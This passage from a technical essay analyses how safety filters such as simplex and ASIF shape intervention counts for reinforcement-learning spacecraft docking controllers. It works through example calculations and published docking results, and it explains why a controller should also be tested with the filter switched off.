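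The engineer may not know in advance which conditions are dangerous. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) defines failure as a continuous function falling to zero or below. The lowest margin in an episode can serve as this function. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a similar function in the cross-entropy method to move the test conditions step by step towards increasingly rare failures. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports that a related adaptive method accurately estimates probabilities between one in 100 and one in 100,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a guarantee for a finite number of samples, which gives a bound on the estimate's error and the confidence level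 for that bound.

These methods can fail without any sign in the results. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025), which tests its method on simulated car racing and aircraft ground-collision avoidance, warns that importance sampling can fail when the test conditions do not properly cover the normal ones. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling* finds estimates less stable when failures occur in several separate regions. A spacecraft filter with many constraints is likely to have such regions, since a deputy may need correcting for speed in one part of its flight and for pointing near the Sun in another. If the search settles on the speed interventions, it can return a precise estimate that leaves out the pointing ones. Running some simulations as ordinary, unweighted episodes gives the engineer some chance of noticing the omission,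 but only if the missing interventions are common enough to appear in that sample.

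## Why the same controller gets different counts under different filters

An intervention count depends on the filter as well as the policy, because the filter's settings determine which commands pass. A calculation for one command shows how much the settings matter, and the docking data show their effect on whole flights.

### One command under three filters

Suppose a deputy is 100 m from the chief, directly ahead of it or behind it on the same orbit, and closing at 0.38 m/s. The deputy has a mass of 12 kg, and its policy asks for 0.2 N towards the chief. The docking speed limit at this distance is 0.2 + 0.002054 × 100 = 0.4054 m/s, so the margin is

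$$
h = 0.4054 - 0.38 = 0.0254 \text{ m/s}.
$$

A simplex filter that looks one second ahead predicts the result of the command. The thrust adds 0.2/12 = 0.0167 m/s, which brings the speed to 0.3967 m/s. In that second the deputy moves to about 99.6 m, where the limit is 0.4046 m/s. The predicted speed is 0.008 m/s below the limit, so the filter passes the command.

An ASIF tests how fast the margin shrinks. As the deputy approaches, the limit falls by 0.002054 × 0.38 = 0.00078 m/s each second, and a forward thrust of $F$ newtons raises the speed by $F/12$ m/s each second. If the strengthening function (the $\alpha$ in the ASIF's formula) is $\alpha(h) = kh$, the command passes when

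$$
\frac{F}{12} + 0.00078 \le kh, \qquad\text{or}\qquad F \le 12\,(0.0254k - 0.00078).
$$

With $k = 0.1$, the filter allows at most 0.021 N of forward thrust, so it cuts the command to about a tenth and records an intervention. With $k = 1.0$, it allows up to 0.295 N, so the same command passes unchanged.

These figures hold for a deputy moving straight along the orbit. At that moment the only orbital acceleration on it is about 0.0008 m/s² sideways, which hardly changes its speed. The calculation also assumes exact measurements of position and speed, constant thrust within each second and no other constraint close to its limit. The two values of $k$ are illustrative because Hamilton and colleagues do not state the function they used.

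Over a short time, the margin changes at a nearly constant rate. A simplex filter that predicts $T$ seconds ahead therefore applies almost the same test as an ASIF with $k = 1/T$. In the example, the one-second simplex filter also passes any command up to about 0.295 N. The two filters differ only for stronger commands, which the ASIF trims and the simplex filter replaces.

The gap between the counts widens when the policy repeats its command. Suppose the policy commands the deputy to speed up until it is 0.005 m/s below the limit and then keep that margin. Under the simplex filter, the deputy gets there in one second without an intervention. The ASIF with $k = 0.1$ lets the margin shrink by only a tenth each second, so the same harmless manoeuvre takes 16 seconds, and the filter intervenes in 15 of them to trim the command.

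### Buffers, look-ahead and checking frequency

Engineers often make a filter more cautious than its constraint requires, to allow for errors in the sensors, the thrusters or the model. The table compares several such settings for the same deputy, and the last row also changes the constraint. The final column gives the share of the thruster's range, from −1 N to 1 N, that the filter would reject.

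| Filter setting | Largest forward thrust that passes | The 0.2 N command | Share of range refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, 0.1 s ahead | 1 N (the thruster's limit) | passes | 0% |
| Simplex, 1 s ahead | 0.295 N | passes | 35% |
| Simplex, 1 s ahead, with a buffer of 0.01 m/s | 0.175 N | intervention | 41% |
| Simplex, 5 s ahead | 0.052 N | intervention | 47% |
| ASIF, *k* = 1.0 | 0.295 N | passes | 35% |
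| ASIF, *k* = 0.1 | 0.021 N | intervention | 49% |
| ASIF, *k* = 0.1, with a speed limit that rises twice as fast with distance | 0.258 N | passes | 37% |

The refused share describes the filter without reference to any policy. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues build a similar measure into a learned filter in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their filter draws a boundary through the possible commands and refuses everything on one side. A number between 0 and 1 sets the boundary's position, and for a single thruster that number equals the refused share.

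A buffer makes the filter intervene a fixed amount before the true limit. In the example, a buffer of one centimetre per second is enough to make the filter intervene on a command it would otherwise have passed, although the true limit has not changed.

A filter that checks more often can safely be more permissive. An ASIF with $k = 2.0$ would pass 0.6 N in the example. If the filter acted once a second, the deputy would reach 0.43 m/s before the next check and break the limit. With checks every $\Delta t$ seconds, $k$ should therefore not exceed $1/\Delta t$. A filter that checks ten times a second can use $k = 10$ and intervene much later. Processors can be fast enough for this rate. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) reports that a learned controller and an explicit ASIF together compute a command in under 20 ms on both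 commercial and radiation-tolerant processors.

Implicit filters also have a horizon, which is the length of the simulated backup flight. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021), which describes the four docking filters in detail, uses a horizon of 5 seconds. That is ample for the speed limit, because the deputy can brake about 100 times as fast as the limit falls, but it would be too short for some other constraints. Suppose the centres must stay 10 m apart, and the deputy is 12 m away and closing at 0.6 m/s. After 5 seconds of full braking it is still 10.04 m away, so the filter finds no violation. But the deputy needs 7.2 seconds to stop, and by then it is 9.84 m away. The short horizon produces fewer interventions because the simulation ends before the violation occurs.

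Some filters calculate their safety margin from a tolerated probability of violation. AutoSafe, the method of *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, mixes the policy's command with a safe one:

$$
u_{\text{sent}} = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{policy}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{safe}}.
$$

The weight $\lambda$ stays at zero while the average margin exceeds $\beta$ times its standard deviation, where $\beta$ depends on the tolerated risk. Suppose the policy in the example is still in training, so its commands vary around 0.2 N with a standard deviation of 0.05 N. After one second the average margin is 0.008 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.0042 m/s. For a 5 per cent risk and normally distributed margins, $\beta$ is 1.64 and the required margin is 0.0069 m/s, so the filter does nothing. For a 0.1 per cent risk, $\beta$ is 3.09 and the required margin is 0.0129 m/s, so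 the filter intervenes. If the safe command is full braking, the formula gives $\lambda \approx 0.04$, and the filter reduces the average command to about 0.15 N. A frozen policy that always gives the same command in the same state has no spread, but errors in the measured speed would still require a similar allowance.

### Four filters in the docking task

Hamilton and colleagues' docking experiments show the same effect over whole episodes. The table covers the PPO policies trained for two-dimensional docking with a penalty for each violation but no filter.

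| Filter in the final test | Interventions per episode, filter on | Share of steps | Violations per episode, filter off | Docking success, on / off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 1.0 | 0.14% | 1.1 | 67% / 68% |
| Explicit ASIF | 135 | 17% | 1.2 | 68% / 69% |
| Implicit simplex | 0.6 | 0.09% | 1.0 | 91% / 93% |
| Implicit ASIF | 138 | 18% | 1.0 | 78% / 76% |

The experimenters trained a new group of ten policies for each filter, using the same recipe, so the rows compare the filters only indirectly. The groups differ, with filter-off success rates from 68 to 93 per cent, but their violation counts are all close to one per episode. Differences between the groups are therefore unlikely to explain why their intervention counts vary by a factor of more than 100.

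The average ASIF correction was about 0.24, a quarter of one thruster's limit, which is too large for rounding errors to explain the gap. Commands for more thrust than the craft can deliver cannot explain it either, because the SAC policies never issue them and show the same pattern. After training with the same penalty, the SAC policies averaged 11 interventions per episode under the explicit simplex filter and 5 under the implicit one, compared with 152 and 242 under the corresponding ASIFs.

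The ASIFs also intervened when the deputy was well below the speed limit. A deputy flying at the limit would cover the distance from 125 m to 20 m in about 310 seconds. Successful filter-off flights in the explicit ASIF group averaged at least about 670 seconds, assuming every failed episode ran for the full 1,000 steps. These policies usually flew well below the limit, so most of their 135 interventions probably came when they accelerated more sharply than the filter's strengthening function allowed. The corrections did little harm, since docking success hardly changed.

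*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* offers a cleaner comparison because it tests all four filters with the same controller. That controller is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design that multiplies the errors in position and velocity by fixed gains. It is deliberately aggressive so that the filters have something to correct. The ASIFs act before the deputy reaches the boundary, while the implicit simplex filter switches rapidly back and forth between the regulator and the backup controller.

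#### Correction sizes

In the table for the penalised PPO policies, the average correction is 0.05 under the explicit simplex filter and 0.24 under the explicit ASIF filter, although an engineer might expect larger corrections from simplex because it intervenes less often. The simplex average may be lower because the averages appear to include a zero for every episode without an intervention, and the simplex group probably had many of those.

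The SAC policies trained without a filter or a penalty allow a fairer comparison. They flew badly enough to trigger interventions in most episodes, and their commands stayed within the thrust limits.

| Filter, two-dimensional docking | Interventions per episode | Mean correction size | Interventions × size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 129 | 0.42 | 54 |
| Explicit ASIF | 280 | 0.39 | 110 |
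| Implicit simplex | 40 | 2.00 | 80 |
| Implicit ASIF | 327 | 0.37 | 120 |

The intervention counts differ by a factor of eight across the filters. Multiplying each count by the size of the corrections gives a rough measure of the total change to the commands, which differs by little more than a factor of two. The implicit simplex filter intervened least often but made the largest corrections, up to a full reversal of one thruster.

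*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls ASIFs minimally invasive and says they intervene more smoothly and gradually than filters that switch directly to a backup. The two implicit filters fit this description, but the explicit simplex corrections were almost as small as those of the explicit ASIF. The two simplex filters may have used different backup controllers; Hamilton and colleagues do not describe the ones used for docking. "Minimally invasive" refers to the size of each correction, so it is consistent with the ASIFs having the highest counts in these data.

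### A filter that intervened on every step

In three-dimensional docking, the implicit ASIF intervened on every step. With this filter on, the PPO policies trained with a violation penalty averaged 723.64 steps and 723.64 interventions per episode. Their docking success fell from 80 per cent with the filter off to 3 per cent with it on. With the filter off, they broke the speed limit about 1.3 times per episode, much like the other penalised groups, so they did not need constant correction.

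The results for the three groups that trained with this filter suggest a fault in the filter itself. One group had no penalty, one had a penalty for interventions, and the third had the filter's commands in its training data. With the filter on, all three had the same average return (−10.4772), episode length (727.078 steps) and success rate (2.9 per cent), with identical standard deviations. With it off, they behaved differently. The average corrections also differed, at 0.96, 0.77 and 5.36, so the policies were still outputting different commands. The simplest explanation is that the filter sent the same commands regardless of the policy's output. An ASIF that works as intended should not do this, because it outputs the safe command closest to the policy's.

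Hamilton and colleagues report that policies did not improve when trained with this filter, and they take this as evidence that explicit filters are better for training. They do not discuss a fault in the filter, but *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) makes one plausible. It describes safety filters as difficult to program by hand, especially advanced ASIFs such as implicit ones, and presents a software framework that computes an ASIF's derivatives automatically to reduce errors. Whatever the cause, this filter's 100 per cent intervention rate provides no information about a policy.

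### Interventions that do not match violations

Another oddity in the three-dimensional data is that the explicit simplex filter never intervened in 1,000 episodes on the PPO policies trained with a violation penalty, even though those policies averaged 0.92 violations per episode without it. The same mismatch appears with the implicit simplex filter and in the groups with near-zero counts mentioned earlier.

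A filter that never changes a command cannot prevent a violation. The filter-on episodes must therefore have contained about as many violations as the filter-off ones, and the returns support this. Each violation lowers the return by at least 0.1, so preventing an average of 0.92 violations per episode should have raised the average return by about 0.09, but the penalised group's return was 2.03 with the filter on and 2.02 with it off.

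The filter and the violation counter therefore probably used different speed limits. The limit in Hamilton and colleagues rises by 2*n* for each metre of distance. They refer readers to *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* for the choice of constraints, but the three-dimensional limit in that paper rises by 4*n*. If the filter used 4*n* and the counter used 2*n*, a deputy flying at 0.5 m/s, 100 m from the chief, would exceed the counter's limit of 0.41 m/s but not the filter's limit of 0.61 m/s.

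SAC policies trained for three-dimensional docking without a filter or penalty averaged a return of −51.7 and 405 violations per episode with the filter off, a loss of about 0.13 per violation. With the explicit simplex filter on, their return was −45.5, which implies around 350 violations at the same loss per violation, but the filter intervened only 82 times. A simplex filter should intervene whenever it predicts a speed above its own limit, so its limit must have been higher than the one in the reward. In two dimensions, the same calculation gives about 106 violations, compared with 129 interventions, so the filter's test and the reward's test may well have agreed.

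Hamilton and colleagues do not discuss the mismatch or mention different speed limits. Their tables put both counts in one column, headed "Interventions/Violations", without defining either, so the different speed limits remain an inference. An engineer could test it by also counting violations with the filter on, which would show how many the filter let through. Until then, the zeros show only that the policies stayed within whatever limit the filter applied, which may not be the published one.

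### Filters designed to intervene less

Recent filter designs penalise needless intervention, so counts can fall from one filter version to the next even if the policy has not improved. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* starts from the predictive safety filter, which plans several steps ahead at each time step. The plan must obey every constraint and end in a region known to be safe, and its first command must be as close as possible to the policy's. The filter needs an accurate model of the craft. The paper's method keeps the form of the optimisation but learns its constraints by trial and error.

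The reward used in that training determines how readily the filter intervenes. Besides the bonus for corrections below a threshold, it includes a fixed penalty for each violation and a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. Raising the penalty for corrections makes the filter less likely to intervene. The paper reports that the filter intervenes less than conventional predictive filters, is safer, and requires less computation.

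A lower count alone would not show that such a filter is better, because a filter can also reduce its count by missing danger. The method therefore includes a separate safety check for craft with linear dynamics. This check uses another optimisation to search all states in the safe set and all commands a policy could give for a case in which the filter would let the craft leave the set. If the craft stays inside even in the worst case, the filter is safe whatever the policy does.

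Eisele and colleagues address a different source of caution, which is uncertainty about how the craft moves. Their filter is trained in a simulator learned from data, and it avoids both states that lead to failure and states where the simulator's predictions are unreliable. Early versions of the filter therefore reject many harmless commands. As the policy gathers data, the simulator becomes reliable in more states and later versions reject fewer commands, so even an unchanged policy could need fewer corrections under a later filter. The training objective also includes a penalty proportional to how much the filter rejects. In simulations of a cart with a pole and a walking robot, they report at least 100 times fewer failures during training than with established safe-learning methods.

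AutoSafe has a "sharpness" parameter, adjustable by the training algorithm, that determines how suddenly the safe command takes over. Lower values make the filter intervene earlier and more gradually, so it may make tiny changes over much of the flight. The intervention count then depends heavily on the tolerance below which the engineer ignores a correction.

An engineer comparing two policies, or the same policy before and after retraining, therefore needs to use the same filter version and settings for both. If the filter keeps learning, the engineer needs to save a copy and use it for every test.

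### Calibrating a filter with reference controllers

An engineer can learn what a given rate means by first flying controllers of known quality through the same filter. At least three are useful:

- a cautious controller, such as a hand-written one that approaches at half the speed limit and changes its thrust gently;
- a random controller, which picks each command evenly from the thruster's range;
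- an unsafe controller, which thrusts towards the chief at full power.

In the single state worked out above, a cautious controller that coasts would trigger neither the one-second simplex filter nor the ASIF with $k = 0.1$. The random controller would trigger the simplex filter 35 per cent of the time and the ASIF 49 per cent, because its rate in any one state equals the share of the thruster's range that the filter rejects. The unsafe controller would trigger both every time. Over a whole flight, these rates depend on where each controller takes the craft, so the engineer needs to run full episodes from the same starting positions as the policy's own tests.

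The docking data contain rough substitutes for a good and a poor reference. PPO policies trained with a violation penalty seldom broke the speed limit, while those trained with neither a penalty nor a filter broke it on a large share of steps.

| Filter, docking task | Penalised policies | Unpenalised policies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex, 2D | 0.14% | 60% | about 440 |
| Explicit ASIF, 2D | 17% | 65% | 3.8 |
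| Implicit simplex, 2D | 0.09% | 30% | about 350 |
| Implicit ASIF, 2D | 18% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Implicit ASIF, 3D | 100% | 100% | 1 |

A rate of 17 per cent is thus normal for a policy that mostly keeps to the limit behind the explicit ASIF, but would be alarming behind the explicit simplex filter. The engineer can place a new policy between the two references with

$$
s = \frac{r - r_{\text{good}}}{r_{\text{poor}} - r_{\text{good}}},
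$$

where $r$ is the policy's intervention rate. A policy with a rate of 25 per cent would score 0.17 under the explicit ASIF and 0.42 under the explicit simplex filter. The score only ranks policies relative to the references, so 0.42 does not mean 42 per cent as dangerous as the poor policies. It also inherits any weakness of the references. The "good" policies behind the explicit simplex filter docked in only two thirds of episodes, so they are good examples of speed control but poor examples of docking.

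Reference flights also test the filter. A good controller should succeed about as often with the filter on as with it off, and the three-dimensional implicit ASIF would have failed this check immediately. An unsafe controller should stop breaking the stated limit once the filter is on. The three-dimensional explicit simplex filter would probably have failed this second check, since the unpenalised SAC policies appear to have kept exceeding the speed limit with it on.

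A simplex filter clearly separates good policies from poor ones, but two good policies may both have no interventions under it. An ASIF with a small $k$ also responds to sharp acceleration well below the limit, so it may distinguish between those two. To choose which filters to log, an engineer can run both on the same flights in monitor-only mode, in which each filter computes and logs its correction without applying it. Both filters then evaluate the same commands in the same states, so any difference between their counts comes from the filters.

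## Testing the controller with the filter off

An engineer can find out what a policy does on its own by running it in simulation without the filter. This test shows whether the policy still completes its task, how often it breaks the constraints, and whether the filter's log accurately reflected its behavior.

### Three runs from each start

The engineer freezes the policy and picks a set of starting states, each with a random seed that fixes the sensor noise and every other random input. The policy then flies from each start three times:

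- with the filter on;
- with the filter off;
- in monitor-only mode, where the filter logs the correction it would have made but the policy's own command goes to the thrusters.

The filter-off and monitor-only flights should be identical. If they differ, the monitoring code is affecting the simulation, and the engineer has to fix it first. After that, the monitor-only run can replace the filter-off run, since it contains the same flight plus a record of what the filter would have done with each command.

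For each run, the simulator records task success, return, violations and fuel. The engineer should compare these separately because one can improve while another gets worse. A filter can use extra fuel by braking, or save fuel by blocking a burn that the policy would later have to undo.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) gives a worked example from robot arms. The policies turn camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of movements. The filter simulates the policy's preferred sequence and, if it predicts a violation, looks for a safer one. In 200 pairs of episodes with and without monitoring, safety differed in one pair and success in none, so the monitoring was almost harmless. In 200 pairs of filtered and unfiltered episodes from one set of ten tasks, the filter made 50 unsafe episodes safe and three safe ones unsafe, which raised the share of safe episodes from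 70.5 to 94 per cent. Those two percentages alone would not show the three episodes that the filter made unsafe. Success fell from 88 to 83 per cent.

Matching the starts of paired runs takes some care. In another set of Bolla's tests, the robot's first decision should have been the same in both runs of each pair, but it differed in 43 of 150 pairs. The analysis excludes those pairs.

The docking tests of Hamilton and colleagues do not appear to be matched in this way. With the explicit simplex filter in three dimensions, one group of PPO policies had no interventions in 1,000 episodes, so its flights should have been the same with the filter on or off. But it docked in 89.9 per cent of episodes with the filter on and 88.7 per cent with it off, and its flights averaged 701 and 715 steps respectively. The two tests must have used different starting positions or different random inputs. In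 a similar group with a single intervention, the success rates differ by 2.9 percentage points. A gap of up to about three points between filter-on and filter-off success in these tables could therefore be due to chance.

The thrust limits also have to be the same in every run. In two dimensions, again with an explicit simplex filter, policies trained on the filter's corrected commands ended their filter-off episodes after only 18 steps on average. With 1 N along each axis, a 12 kg deputy can cover about 19 m in those 18 seconds, but it starts at least 80 m from the docking region and 50 m from the outer boundary. The policies' average return of −22.7 is also far too low for the speeds 1 N could produce in that time. The simulator most likely carried out commands beyond the stated thrust limit. The other groups discussed below flew much longer on average, and a 1 N thruster could have produced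 those flights.

### Why interventions are not prevented violations

The intervention rate can underestimate how often a policy would break a constraint without the filter. SAC policies trained for two-dimensional docking with neither a filter nor a penalty averaged 129 interventions in 980 steps (13 per cent) behind the explicit simplex filter. With the filter off, they averaged 375 violations in 936 steps (40 per cent).

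The two figures are averages of different events over different states. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the filter would change the policy's command in state $x$, and 0 otherwise. Let $B(x)$ be 1 if state $x$ breaks a constraint. If $d_{\text{on}}$ and $d_{\text{off}}$ describe how often the craft visits each state with the filter on and off, then

$$
R_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_{\text{on}}}[I(x)], \qquad
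V_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_{\text{off}}}[B(x)].
$$

$R_{\text{on}}$ is the intervention rate with the filter on, and $V_{\text{off}}$ is the violation rate with the filter off. Every intervention changes where the craft goes next, so a filtered craft may never reach the states where an unfiltered craft spends most of its time.

Suppose a deputy is flying 0.05 m/s below its speed limit. Its policy brakes gently as the limit falls, holding whatever margin it has, but at one point it commands full thrust towards the chief for a second. A simplex filter blocks that burn, and the deputy keeps its margin for the remaining 200 seconds with only one intervention. With the filter off, the burn adds 0.083 m/s and puts the deputy 0.033 m/s over the limit. The policy then keeps the deputy that far over the limit, so the one bad command causes about 200 logged violations.

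A monitor-only run supplies the missing link between the two averages. It measures $M_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_{\text{off}}}[I(x)]$, the share of steps on which the filter would have intervened along the unfiltered flight. The gap then splits in two:

$$
V_{\text{off}} - R_{\text{on}} = \underbrace{(M_{\text{off}} - R_{\text{on}})}_{\text{change in states}} + \underbrace{(V_{\text{off}} - M_{\text{off}})}_{\text{change in event}}.
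$$

For the SAC policies, the whole gap is 27 percentage points. Hamilton and colleagues did not publish monitor-only runs, so how much each part contributes is unknown. The monitor-only rate can also mislead, because once the craft is outside the safe set, the filter may flag nearly every command or find no safe one. The engineer should log those steps separately.

The ratio of filter-off violations to interventions is not fixed. The SAC policies above had about three violations for every intervention. The matching group with an implicit simplex filter had nearly eight (312 violations against 40 interventions), probably because that filter's much larger corrections left the deputy further inside the safe set. For the PPO policies trained without a filter or penalty, interventions outnumber violations, and with an ASIF the ratio can exceed 100 to one.

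A filter can even push a policy into states where the policy performs worse. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tested robot policies trained to imitate recorded movements. A filter based on a control barrier function, which works on the same principle as an ASIF, often pushed the robot away from the recorded positions, and the policies struggled to recover. The paper's own filter slows the robot but keeps it on its planned path. In simulation, the policies' overall success rate was 51 per cent higher with this filter than with the barrier filter. On the real robot, the policies succeeded about 80 per cent of the time with or without the paper's filter.

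#### A comparison that does carry over

One measure escapes the change in states. Until the filter's first intervention, the filtered and unfiltered flights from the same start are the same flight. The time to the first intervention and the share of episodes with any intervention are therefore the same in a filter-on run and a monitor-only run. If the filter never intervenes in an episode, the unfiltered flight is identical to the filtered one from start to finish. Provided that the filter really does prevent violations, that flight is also safe. It follows that

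$$
P(\text{violation in an unfiltered episode}) \;\le\; P(\text{intervention in a filtered episode}).
$$

A log with no interventions is therefore evidence about the unfiltered policy. If the filter never intervened in 1,000 independent episodes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3 per cent on the share of filtered episodes with an intervention. The same bound applies to the share of unfiltered episodes with a violation, provided the simulator and the range of starting conditions are the same. A log with many interventions gives a much looser bound. The inequality covers only the share of episodes with a violation, so it doesn't limit the number of violations within an episode.

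The engineer can also use the inequality to test the filter. The three-dimensional explicit simplex filter fails this test, which is consistent with the earlier suspicion that this filter and the violation counter used different speed limits.

### Policies that depend on the filter

To find policies that depend on the filter, Hamilton and colleagues look for a large drop in return and success when it is off. The table shows some of their PPO groups, with ten policies in each.

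| Filter and docking task | How the policies trained | Docking success, on / off | Return, on / off | Violations per episode, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit simplex, 2D | with the filter, no penalty | 92% / 34% | 2.0 / −22.4 | 148 |
| Implicit simplex, 2D | with the filter and a penalty for interventions | 73% / 46% | 1.8 / −18.0 | 148 |
| Implicit simplex, 2D | no filter, no penalty | 73% / 27% | 1.7 / −22.1 | 144 |
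| Implicit simplex, 2D | no filter, penalty for violations | 91% / 93% | 2.2 / 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Explicit ASIF, 2D | with the filter and a penalty for interventions | 93% / 80% | 1.8 / −15.3 | 153 |
| Explicit ASIF, 2D | no filter, penalty for violations | 68% / 69% | 1.7 / 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Implicit simplex, 3D | with the filter and a penalty for interventions | 89% / 92% | 2.0 / 2.1 | 1.2 |

The policies in the first row docked in 92 per cent of episodes with the implicit simplex filter and in 34 per cent without it. With the filter off, they broke the speed limit on 84 per cent of steps, compared with 0.14 per cent for the violation-penalised policies in the fourth row. An engineer who saw only the filtered flights would have judged the two groups about equally good, because the fourth-row policies docked in 91 per cent of episodes.

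Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies sometimes learn to depend on the filter. In three dimensions, policies trained with the same type of filter and the same penalty docked in 89 per cent of episodes with the filter on and 92 per cent with it off. The filter intervened only once in 1,000 filtered episodes, so it can't have been responsible for their success. The three-dimensional filter may have enforced a looser speed limit, which makes the comparison with the second row imperfect, but the result still shows that training with a filter doesn't always make a policy dependent on it.

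They take the larger spread of results in the dependent groups as a sign that only some of the ten policies became dependent on the filter. In the first row, the spread in return is ±15.4 with the filter off and ±0.4 with it on. This is suggestive, but the published spreads don't distinguish variation between policies from variation between episodes. An engineer who has chosen one policy therefore has to test that policy with the filter off.

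The policies in the third row of the table were trained without a filter, but their success still fell from 73 to 27 per cent when the filter was off. By the on/off comparison alone, they look about as dependent as the first two groups. But Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can only arise in policies trained with a filter, and their table of dependent groups leaves this group out. The filter was making up for faults that these policies already had. A filter-off test can therefore detect dependence, but the engineer needs comparison policies trained without a filter to learn whether training with a filter caused it.

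#### How a filter masks faults

In the two explicit ASIF rows, the filter reverses the apparent order of the two groups. With the filter on, the policies trained with the filter and a penalty look clearly better than the other group. They docked in 93 per cent of episodes against 68 per cent, had a slightly higher return, and finished in 512 steps on average instead of 794. But with the filter off, they averaged 153 violations per episode, while the other group averaged 1.2.

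With the filter off, the filter-trained policies also docked more often, in 80 per cent of episodes against 69 per cent for the other group. They were good at reaching the chief and stopping there, but flew much of the way too fast. The speed limit exists to prevent this fault, which the ASIF hid by holding the speed down. The intervention log gave only weak evidence of the fault. The ASIF intervened on 39 per cent of these policies' steps and 17 per cent of the other group's, a ratio of about two, whereas the two groups' violation rates with the filter off differed by a factor of about 250.

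Even in a filter-off test, the task success rate can hide a controller's dependence on the filter. One group of policies trained behind the explicit simplex filter without a penalty docked in 85 per cent of episodes with the filter on and 83 per cent with it off, but averaged 155 violations per episode without it.

### Ranking policies by their interventions

If an engineer only wants to know which of several policies is best, the intervention rate only has to rank them correctly. The docking data can be used to check whether it does. For each filter, the five training arrangements give five groups of PPO policies, which makes ten pairs. The table shows how many pairs have the same order whether the groups are ranked by interventions with the filter on or by violations with it off. It leaves out a pair if the filter intervened no more than once in either group.

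| Filter and docking task | Same order, counted per step | Same order, counted per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex, 2D | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Explicit ASIF, 2D | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Implicit simplex, 2D | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Implicit ASIF, 2D | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Explicit simplex, 3D | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Explicit ASIF, 3D | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Implicit simplex, 3D | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
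| Implicit ASIF, 3D | no ranking; every group is at or near 100% | no ranking |

The rankings agree in 64 of 68 pairs when violations are counted per step, but in only 44 when they are counted per episode. Guessing would give about 34. Most of the difference comes from the policies trained on the filter's corrected commands. Their filter-off episodes usually ended within about 20 steps, which limited them to about 20 violations, so counting per episode makes some of the worst policies in the study look fairly safe.

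The per-step result is encouraging, but much of the agreement comes from easy comparisons. In several pairs, one group almost never broke the limit and the other broke it on half its steps or more, so any sensible measure would separate them. Some of the other pairs differ by too little to rank reliably. The agreement also covers only groups with the same type of filter in the same task. Each row is an average over ten policies, so the result does not show that the log can be used to rank individual policies correctly.

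The intervention rate is most misleading for the policies that most clearly depend on the filter. Policies trained behind the two-dimensional implicit simplex filter without a penalty had interventions on 28 per cent of steps, slightly fewer than the 30 per cent for policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. With the filter off, they had the highest violation rate of the five groups, 84 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the policies that had never trained with a filter. An engineer comparing policies with different training histories should therefore not rely on the intervention rate alone.

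### Faults outside the filter's constraints

A filter can expose only the faults that bring the craft close to one of its constraints. In the inspection task, no constraint concerns how much of the chief the deputy has observed. A deputy that parks at a safe distance and observes one side for the whole episode would cause no interventions and miss half the surface. A policy that zigzags gently, well below the speed limit, wastes fuel without triggering a simplex filter. Even the fuel limit in the 2023 inspection task would reveal the waste only when the fuel had nearly run out.

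In the docking task, the PPO policies penalised for violations and paired with the explicit simplex filter seldom needed correcting, but they docked in only about two thirds of episodes, whether the filter was on or off. The filter was neither causing nor preventing the failures, so the engineer has to look for the fault in the policy, using measures of task performance.

Improved safety can also distract from the fact that a policy rarely completes its task. In one of Bolla's simulated kitchen tasks, which involves a coffee mug, the filter raised the share of safe episodes by 51 percentage points. The robot completed the task in 8.5 per cent of episodes without the filter and 12.8 per cent with it.

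Comparing filter-on and filter-off runs from the same starting states helps locate a fault. A failure that occurs in both probably comes from the policy and involves something the filter doesn't constrain. If a violation occurs only with the filter off, the filter was masking it. If the policy fails only with the filter on, the filter or its interaction with the policy is suspect. The three-dimensional implicit ASIF is the clearest example of this last pattern, and without the filter-off test, an engineer could easily have discarded good policies because of it.

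### Does dependence matter if the filter always runs?

Some researchers see no fault in a policy that depends on its safety filter. On this view, the filtered system is the one to judge because the spacecraft will fly with the filter on, and the policy's behaviour without it is hypothetical. *Safety Filtering While Training* accepts that a policy may come to depend on the filter, but does not regard this as a problem if the filter stays on in use. In its drone simulations, one policy's average return fell from 212.6 to 11.2 without the filter.

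Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, give this position a mathematical basis. They define a perfect filter as one that always sends a safe command and never changes a command that was already safe. Here "safe" means that the craft is certain to stay inside the largest possible safe set. They then compare the best return that any policy can earn behind the filter with the best return that any safe policy can earn without it, and prove that the two are equal:

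$$
\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi}_{\text{filtered}}(x) \;=\; \max_{\pi\ \text{safe}}\; V^{\pi}(x) \qquad \text{for every state } x \text{ in the safe set.}
$$

The equality holds because safe policies and filtered policies can produce the same behavior. A perfect filter never changes a safe policy's commands, so the policy behaves the same with the filter on. Any policy combined with the filter is itself a safe policy, because only safe commands reach the craft. A policy whose return behind the filter is close to the best achievable there is therefore just as close to the best safe policy's return, as long as the same filter stays in place. In Oh and colleagues' simulations, the filtered policies broke no constraints during training and matched or beat the unfiltered ones in final performance.

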